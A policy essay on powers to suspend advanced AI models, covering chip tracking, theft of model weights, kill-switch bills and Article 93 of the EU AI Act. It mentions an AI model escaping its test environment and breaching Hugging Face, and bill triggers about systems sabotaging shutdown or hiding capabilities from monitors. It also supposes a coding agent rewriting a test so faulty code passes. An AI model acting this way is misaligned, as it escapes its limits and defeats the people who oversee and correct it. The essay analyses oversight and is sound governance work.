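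Chipmakers still objected to the mechanisms, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also warned that they could damage foreign trust in American chips. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's claim of potential infeasibility hard to believe, at least for trackers.

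The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill. The Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A draft that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gave the department up to a year to issue its final rule.

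Even then, the Act would give an official who discovered a diverted chip no legal or technical means of turning it off. Foster plans to propose a way to do so in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. Some critics of the Chip Security Act had warned in 2025 that location tracking would lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Foster's plan suggests that they were right about what some of the Act's sponsors wanted, though Congress may not pass the bill.

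## Stolen and openly released model weights

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't stop someone who has stolen its weights from running it, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A stolen carbon allowance stays in the registry system, where an administrator can freeze it under current rules. Model weights are a file, so a thief takes a copy and the developer keeps the original. Whoever has the copy can run it on any suitable machine without anyone's permission.

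Courts spent years deciding who should keep stolen allowances, but ordering a thief to return a stolen model would not help the developer, which still has the model. The developer needs the thief to delete every copy, and it cannot know how many exist.

The thief may also get a less restricted model than paying customers do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so somebody who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without classifiers. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone who holds the weights can usually retrain it to comply.

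Running a stolen model is fairly cheap. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each would have some memory left over. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 16 chips would cost the thief $40 an hour.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its weights to approved researchers. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

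The link led to a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of the file to one another. No central server holds the file, so Meta had nobody to ask to remove it. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to download from several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Meta took action against the sites it could reach. On 20 March its contractor sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a repository called llama-dl (Meta, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). The contractor alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

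According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored the material after the user replied that it didn't qualify for copyright, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal action. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

The LLaMA leak is a poor test of what a determined owner could achieve. Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers, and it later released most of its Llama models openly, so it had little reason to sue. But winning a case against one GitHub user wouldn't have removed the torrents.

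Meta had also lost the ability to correct the model. That June, two US senators complained in a letter that LLaMA would write a scam message posing as somebody's son in need of money (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). ChatGPT refused the same request. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's behaviour for every user at once, but people who already had LLaMA could ignore any new version from Meta.

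### What can still be done after a theft

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal from hosting sites | People who want an easy download | Torrent users and anyone who already has the file |
| Matching of known files | People who upload an unchanged copy | Anyone who alters or encrypts the file |
| Refusal by cloud providers | Thieves whose accounts a cooperating provider can identify | People with their own chips, and customers of providers that don't cooperate |
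| Court orders | Named people and companies in countries that enforce the order | Anonymous holders and foreign governments |
| Sanctions on users | Companies that need foreign banks, customers or chips | Criminals under false names, and states already under sanctions |

A hosting site blocks known files by computing a hash of each upload, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and rejecting any file whose hash is on a list. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. People routinely round a model's numbers so that it will run on cheaper machines, so exact matching would miss many copies that nobody had tried to disguise. Software could detect modified copies by comparing the weights themselves, but not if the uploader had encrypted them.

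Cloud providers have the same problem with encrypted files, so they are more likely to catch a thief through a tip about a particular account. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum told a congressional subcommittee that its six members already share information about threats to the most advanced AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members, so a warning could reach the three largest cloud companies quickly. But a thief who needs only two servers could still rent them from a small company that never receives the warning.

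If the thief sells access to the model, the developer can ask the service questions and compare the answers with its own model's. The developer can't do this with someone who runs the model privately.

A court order requires a legal claim as well as a defendant. It isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author. Trade-secret law is probably a better basis for suing a thief, but that claim weakens once so many people have the file that it is no longer secret.

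Sanctions work mainly by deterrence. A company with American customers has much more to lose if the US government catches it using a stolen model than an intelligence service running one in its own building.

All of these measures work best in the first hours, when there may be only one copy, on one rented machine. Austria recovered its stolen allowances in 2011 because they were still in accounts that investigators could identify. A cloud provider might similarly contain stolen weights if it isolated the thief's machine before the thief made another copy.

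### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026, but some breaches have given people access to a model without its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The models they reached included Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the route had been open for several weeks, that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, closing the route would not have stopped them from using the model.

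The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed internal datasets and users' credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026), which mentions no theft of frontier weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies may not disclose breaches. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board about a 2023 breach of an internal forum but didn't tell the public. The company reasoned that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the hacker seemed to have no government ties.

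Reporting rules may not reveal a theft either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would count unauthorised copying of weights out of a company as a "critical safety incident".

### What has to be in place beforehand

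One precaution is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A million answers of two kilobytes each come to two gigabytes, or 0.2% of a one-terabyte file of weights. A thief could copy that file in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying takes almost 12 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. The limit has to apply to all the machines together, or the thief can take a piece of the file from each.

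Anthropic described limits of this kind in a May 2025 report on protecting weights from attackers who don't work for a government. It also described systems that require two people to authorise an action, much like the second approver in the carbon registry.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights also reduces the risk of theft. Every data centre that serves a model needs the weights, so a model sold through several cloud platforms is stored in many places, and an attacker can target the staff and software at each one. But with fewer copies, a company may have to serve customers more slowly or turn some away at busy times.

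A developer could make a stolen file useless by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on a separate server. Before a chip can run the model, it has to send that server signed proof of its identity and of the software it is running. If the developer has approved both, the server releases the key and the chip decrypts the weights in memory that other programs can't read.

This arrangement would give the developer something close to a carbon registry, because its server would have to approve each machine. The developer could suspend an encrypted copy, even a stolen one, by withholding the key. Unlike a chip licence, this would stop one model without affecting anything else the chip runs. But the protection would end permanently if someone got an unencrypted copy out, perhaps through a flaw in the chip or with help from an employee who approves the software.

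In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technical readiness of weight security in general as "medium" and that of models that run only on specific hardware as "low". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use protected hardware throughout a model's development. It chose two other projects instead: a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to verify which weights had produced an answer. That verification should help detect tampering with a model, but it can't detect copying.

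### Current commitments and outside assessments

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of "major hardening" of the company's internal systems by 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but its scaling policy describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Outsiders can't fully check the company's progress because it removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

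In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", although its prototypes had not focused on physical security. It also says it can't assure any particular level of protection against future attackers.

The usual measure of how well a company protects its model weights from theft is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at Security Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 might stop most of their top-priority operations.

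*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on company security, puts frontier AI companies at roughly Level 3. It credits Anthropic with some Level 4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data fall short because the network enforces them, and Level 4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay is one outsider's judgement, based largely on what the companies have published.

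Anthropic's policy recommends Level 4 for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. RAND has called robust protection against state attackers "currently not possible" and says companies will need help from national security agencies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the policy. If these assessments are right, foreign intelligence services are the thieves most likely to succeed and the least affected by takedowns, courts and sanctions.

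Broader safety ratings provide little information about this risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance but does not grade weight security separately. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An outside review of Anthropic's risk reports would be more informative. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request one. The trust had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

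### Stopping an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. A government that later decides the model is dangerous can order hosting sites to remove it, order cloud companies to stop offering it as a service, and forbid the developer to publish new versions. These orders would stop most new users in the countries that enforce them, but they wouldn't affect copies on private servers or modified versions made by other people.

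The best time to act is therefore before release. Barnett and colleagues give limits on open release their highest readiness rating, because a developer only has to refrain from publishing. A government could delay a release while testers examine the model, and lift the delay if they find nothing alarming. After publication, a suspension mostly affects people who obey the law or haven't yet downloaded the model.

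Removing an open-weight model from hosting sites would also cut off some defenders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions investigators need to ask. If hosting sites had removed GLM the week before, a company in Hugging Face's position might have lost a useful tool, while an attacker who had already downloaded it would have kept it.

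### How long suspending a closed model helps

Open models also limit what a government gains by suspending a hosted, or "closed", model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the estimate held for Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, an open model about as capable would be available to download by roughly 9 October. A suspension lasting beyond then would still deprive Anthropic's customers of Fable 5, but anyone with enough chips could run a comparable model.

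The real delay could be longer or shorter than four months, because that figure describes models in general, and open models may be further behind in one dangerous skill and closer in another. Suspending a closed model might also lengthen the delay if developers of open models have been training on its answers, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing. Anyone who steals the closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up.

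Four months can still be valuable if people use them to prepare. Software companies could find and fix many of the flaws that a new model would help attackers exploit, especially if vetted defenders kept access to the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that detection and countermeasures for biological threats take longer to scale up, so those threats are harder to prepare for in that time.

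## Who may order a suspension and how it can be challenged

A government can suspend a dangerous model for a few months only if the law authorizes someone to order it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which Congress hadn't designed for switching off a model. US and UK legislators have proposed powers for that purpose, and the European Union already has one.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

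Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give a shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill has two financial thresholds. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about 4,600 chips running for a year. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

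The revenue threshold leaves gaps. A start-up that released its first powerful model in January would be exempt until the following year, however dangerous the model was. A developer that gives its weights away might never earn enough to be covered. CISA could close these gaps, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after, taking into account how developers make their weights available. CISA could also widen the definitions in ways that Congress didn't expect.

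Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the service, and would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is a long time in an emergency, given that Anthropic's entire suspension in June lasted 18 days.

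### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- The system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
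- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the first requires damage. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes. On a literal reading, the agent has pursued an unintended goal, so the secretary could issue an order. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That should rule out a full shutdown over a rewritten test, but the secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

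The bill is much narrower on crime. It leaves out people who steal weights, and it leaves out fraud by customers unless the model's own unintended conduct causes deaths or damage on the required scale. Companies would have to be able to suspend an account that they or the secretary thought might break the law, but the emergency power to order such a suspension would still depend on a covered incident.

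The exemption for structured testing may put the July intrusion at Hugging Face outside the bill. OpenAI said it happened "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast adds that OpenAI hadn't released one of the models involved, and that the bill is about systems offered to others. The bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, so the department could reasonably argue that the exemption doesn't apply because the models had escaped from theirs. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way.

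### How a company could fight an order

Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If it asks right at the deadline, the secretary has until 8 March to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company has until 30 April to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill doesn't require it to ask the secretary first, so it could go to court on the first day and ask the judges to pause the order.

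The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. If the company repairs the fault on 20 March, it has already missed the deadline for reconsideration. It can still go to court until 30 April, but judges reviewing the original order might find that it was justified on 1 March. After that, the bill gives the company no procedure for showing that the danger has passed. The secretary could presumably lift the order at any time but would have no duty to review it.

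Customers would have even less protection, because only the company could petition. The secretary would report the reasons to Congress, with no deadline. Nonpublic information the company gave the department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers might not be able to find out what had gone wrong.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is almost 15 times the system's average daily revenue. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of average daily revenue. The largest companies might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to obey, so it is important that the secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

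The bill also doesn't override state law. If California adopted Newsom's recommendations, a company could satisfy one government and still be under an order from the other.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

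### The Senate bill that Rand Paul blocked

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer rather than the government would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

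On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause further delay.

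One objection was enough to stop the bill, so we can infer little from its failure about how many senators support it. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) describes the bill as the latest of several failed attempts by Congress to advance AI legislation.

Paul's worry about prescription software applies less to the House bill, because few medical programs would meet its thresholds. But the bill also covers companies whose products incorporate someone else's large model, so a very successful medical product built on one could still be covered.

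### Britain's last-resort powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties backed a shutdown power, which Sobel proposed as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have let ministers write regulations allowing a Secretary of State, a senior cabinet minister, to shut down a data centre or an AI system that the centre makes available.

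The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of important computer systems, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. Such a risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could have acted before any of that harm happened, but only after the systems had been compromised.

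Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, supported the amendment partly because it would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text doesn't support this very well, because the emergency had to involve an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would leave out a model still in training. The text fits his other example much better, in which attackers use a British data centre for cyberattacks.

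Sobel's version was stronger than the House bill on scrutiny and reopening. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. A data centre could have resumed only after reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent another. Operators would also have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

The amendment's appeal procedure was flawed because it excluded operators that obeyed the first shutdown direction. If an operator broke the rules and officials closed the premises or turned off the machines, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. An operator that obeyed would have had to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision, in which damages are hard to get. Computer Weekly reports that operators would have received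 as much notice as possible beforehand, but the amendment required written notice only of action already taken.

The government didn't endorse the amendment. On 16 June, the Commons passed the bill without the shutdown power, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

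### What the British government proposed instead

In the Lords, the government proposed a different power called "vendor-related directions" (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove, disable or modify it. The minister would have to consider the supplier a risk to national security and the order necessary and proportionate.

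A minister worried about an AI model could order electricity companies to stop using it while allowing everyone else to continue. Such an order might be proportionate where a full shutdown wouldn't be, and it wouldn't require the developer's cooperation.

The safeguards have wide exceptions. The minister would normally consult both the organisation and the supplier, give reasons, and allow a reasonable time to comply. But the minister could skip consultation and withhold reasons on national security grounds, and could forbid the organisation to disclose that the order existed. Customers might then not know why a service had changed.

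MPs had already argued over secrecy under the bill's existing power to issue national-security directions. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that the government had redacted, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

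On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that officials were also considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents and how to learn from near misses. A week later the government proposed another amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that its purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules will follow after consultation with industry.

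Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the October clause as much broader than that. She says officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. These powers would let officials investigate systems but not switch them off. They could still help with a suspension, because test results would help a minister decide whether a model is dangerous.

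In late October the bill was at its last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, who were due to debate the new clause on 26 October. Any changes the Lords made would also need the agreement of the Commons.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and may use it where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

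In a careful investigation, a panel of independent scientists might first alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission could then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model if the documents weren't enough, and open a "structured dialogue" about possible remedies. The provider might offer commitments, which the Commission could make binding before closing the matter.

The dialogue is optional, and the article expressly requires an evaluation only before the Commission requests measures to mitigate a systemic risk, not before it requests a withdrawal. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards. In theory, it could therefore request a withdrawal within about a day.

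The Commission would probably struggle to justify a withdrawal that quickly without evidence from an evaluation. It also can't switch the model off itself. If a provider refused, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and hear its defence before imposing a fine, and the model could keep running throughout. Article 93 is therefore better suited to dangers that develop over months than to those that spread overnight.

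A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court within two months. As under the House bill, the challenge doesn't automatically pause the decision, but the court can. Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and doesn't specify what a provider has to show before its model can return.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Sobel's amendment (not adopted) | Article 93 (in force) |
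| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Who decides | US Secretary of Homeland Security | UK Secretary of State | European Commission |
| Measures | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or data centre | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
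| Notice | None required beforehand; the company tells users afterwards | Report to Parliament within seven days | Usually ten working days, less if urgent |
| Duration | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours; court within 60 days | High Court for enforcement action; otherwise judicial review | General Court within two months |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
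| Reopening | No condition | Incident report and measures against a repeat | No condition, though the provider can offer commitments |

### Should a government hold the switch?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports Ted Lieu's bill and said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when those systems malfunction. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued in a statement released by Lieu's office that the bill would also help business, since customers will trust developers who can stop their own systems.

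These are good reasons to make companies build a switch, but Kennedy's bill would do that without letting officials operate it. The case for a government power is that a company may not use its own switch. It may disagree about the danger, fear losing customers to a competitor that keeps going, or be reluctant to admit a mistake. The harm from leaving a system running could also fall mostly on people who aren't its customers, in which case the company would have too little reason to stop. Lieu therefore wants the government to have "clear authority and process" as well.

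The June order strengthens his argument about process. The US government showed that it could force a model offline without a dedicated power, using a private letter that provided for no hearing and had no expiry date. A dedicated law could set a clearer trigger and give the company a route to court. But Lieu's bill wouldn't stop officials from using export controls instead, so an administration could still avoid the bill's requirements by sending a letter.

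Opponents in Britain worry about how officials would use the power. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes objects that the government's amendments could make companies submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing them. He and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* also raise the concern that the bill gives more power to ministers than to the people who scrutinise them. Smith complains that the government introduced its October clause so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it.

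Similar worries apply to Lieu's bill. An official under political pressure could use a minor loss-of-control incident to take an unpopular company's model offline, then leave the order in place after the company had fixed the fault. Even the threat of an order could be enough to extract concessions, and a company that gave in would have no order to appeal. If a few companies provide most of the advanced models, one department would also gain influence over a large part of the economy.

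Delay also has drawbacks. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She argues that Britain needs quick access to foreign models to find and fix security flaws. The figures don't show whether faster access would make British users safer.

Requiring companies to keep a working switch is easy to defend. A government power to operate it is justified when a company won't act, but Lieu's draft makes that power too easy to abuse. Its loosest triggers don't require any harm, and a company that has repaired its system can't demand a new decision. Sobel's amendment shows that a bill can include parliamentary scrutiny and a reopening condition without slowing the first shutdown.

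### When the model is in another country

A government has the most control over a model when the developer, servers and users are all in its own country. Britain is often in a weaker position because, as Smith points out, it has no domestic developer of advanced general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones.

Suppose a British minister wants to suspend an American model that runs in Virginia. Closing a British data centre wouldn't affect it. If the developer also runs a copy in London, the minister could have that copy shut down, but requests might simply go to Virginia instead. The minister has three more promising options:

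- Order British organisations to stop using the model. The government's vendor-related directions would allow this for essential services, wherever the supplier is based.
- Tell the developer to stop serving British customers and penalise it if it refuses. This works best if the developer has British revenue, staff or assets to lose.
- Make internet providers block the service. Determined users could get round the block with software that disguises their location.

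The EU relies mainly on the second option. The AI Act covers foreign providers that offer models in the EU and requires most of them to appoint a representative there. A provider has a strong reason to comply if it does a lot of business in Europe, but very little to fear from a fine if it has no customers or assets there.

The same principle would extend Britain's October clause abroad. Smith explains that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could come within the bill as a "critical supplier", even if the product was built on an open-weight model. An inspector would still need the developer's cooperation or help from its home government to enter a building overseas.

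The United States can reach much further because so many developers and cloud companies are American. An order to an American developer can cut off British customers without the British government's agreement, as it did in June. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed British kill switch but said it solved only half the problem, because dependence on foreign technology lets other governments cut off access too. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells a domestic alternative, but June's events support it. In a survey by Proton, which also sells alternatives to American services, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access. On the day the Commons passed the cyber bill, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy for reducing such risks, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience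 (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Cutting off local users doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. If an AI system running in Virginia were attacking British hospitals, an order to stop British customers from using it wouldn't stop the attack. Britain could block some incoming traffic, but it would need the operator or the US government to shut the system down. Lieu's bill doesn't require the ten deaths to be American, so the US secretary could issue an order because of deaths in Britain, but the bill would give the British government no right to demand one.

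## Deciding whether to suspend, how widely and for how long

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an emergency order would have to be "proportionate", but the bill gives officials no method for working out what that means. An official with a few hours and incomplete evidence could start with four questions:

1. Is the threat real?
2. Would a stop reduce it?
3. Would a narrower stop do as well?
4. What would the stop cost people who did nothing wrong?

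In the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and it had to guess which report the order relied on. This made it hard for the company to correct any mistake in the evidence before its customers lost access.

The suspension may also have done little good. *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security experts' open letter named Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet among the models with the same abilities. The order left both running. If the experts were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have continued with another Anthropic model.

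### A rule for comparing harm and cost

An official can put rough numbers on the answers. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and h the harm it does each day if it is. Let s be the share of that harm that would continue through substitution, and c the daily cost of the stop. Suspend only if:

p × h × (1 − s) > c

The left side is the harm that the official can expect the stop to prevent each day.

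Suppose criminals may be using a hosted model to attack banks. (The figures here are invented.) If the threat is real, the attacks do $100 million of damage a day. Suspending the model would prevent $50 million of that, because the rest would continue through other models. It would also cost honest customers $20 million a day, whether or not the threat is real. The official should therefore suspend the model only if p, the probability that the threat is real, is above 20/50, or 0.4.

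If the criminals could switch models so easily that 90% of the damage would continue, the stop would prevent at most $10 million of damage a day but cost $20 million, so it wouldn't be worth ordering even if the threat were certain. With these costs, once s reaches 0.8, the stop isn't worth ordering however probable the threat is.

Honest customers can switch models too, which lowers c, so the official has to ask who can use a substitute and how quickly. A stop does little good and a lot of harm if criminals can switch much faster than honest customers. For example, a criminal can download an unvetted open-weight model in an afternoon, while a hospital might need months to approve one.

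A full suspension can pass this test and still be a poor choice. Suppose p is 0.6 and s is 0.5, and the provider could instead freeze only the suspicious accounts. The freeze would prevent 60% of the damage that a full suspension would prevent, and would cost only $1 million a day.

| Measure | Damage prevented per day | Cost per day | Net benefit per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account freeze | $18 million | $1 million | $17 million |
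| Full suspension | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Change from widening the freeze to everyone | $12 million more | $19 million more | $7 million less |

The freeze is the better choice here even though it prevents less damage than the full stop. It would remain better as long as it prevented more than about 37% of the damage that the full stop would prevent. The full stop would become the better choice if the threat did more than about $158 million of damage a day.

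Read strictly, the third question gives a different answer. The freeze doesn't do "as well" as the full stop because it prevents less damage, so an official who rejected a suspension only when a milder measure was equally effective would order the full stop. Most narrower measures are at least slightly less effective, so a better test is to compare the extra damage a wider suspension would prevent with the extra harm it would cause.

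### Where the rule breaks down

The rule applies only when damage arrives steadily and money can make up for it. The theft of model weights or the release of a dangerous virus happens once, and nobody can undo it. For such threats, the official should compare the total cost of the stop with the loss multiplied by how much the stop reduces its probability. A ten-day stop at $20 million a day costs $200 million. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the stop is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points.

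Nobody can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.4% in an afternoon, so an official who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any suspension. The official should therefore need more than a frightening scenario, and should also have evidence about the particular system, such as a test that others can repeat.

The probability may also be unknown for more ordinary threats. If experts put p anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, the official only needs to decide whether it is above 0.4. Investigators can often test a model while customers continue using it, so stopping it before they finish makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible or when continued use would destroy evidence.

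Costs can also grow with time. Suppose the daily cost starts at $20 million and rises by $2 million each day as customers run out of workarounds. A full stop that prevents $30 million of damage a day is worth keeping for five days and breaks even on the sixth. If new evidence then raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, the stop prevents $40 million a day and is worth keeping through the tenth day. Substitution may also grow, because criminals have more time to find another model.

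### What large outages have cost

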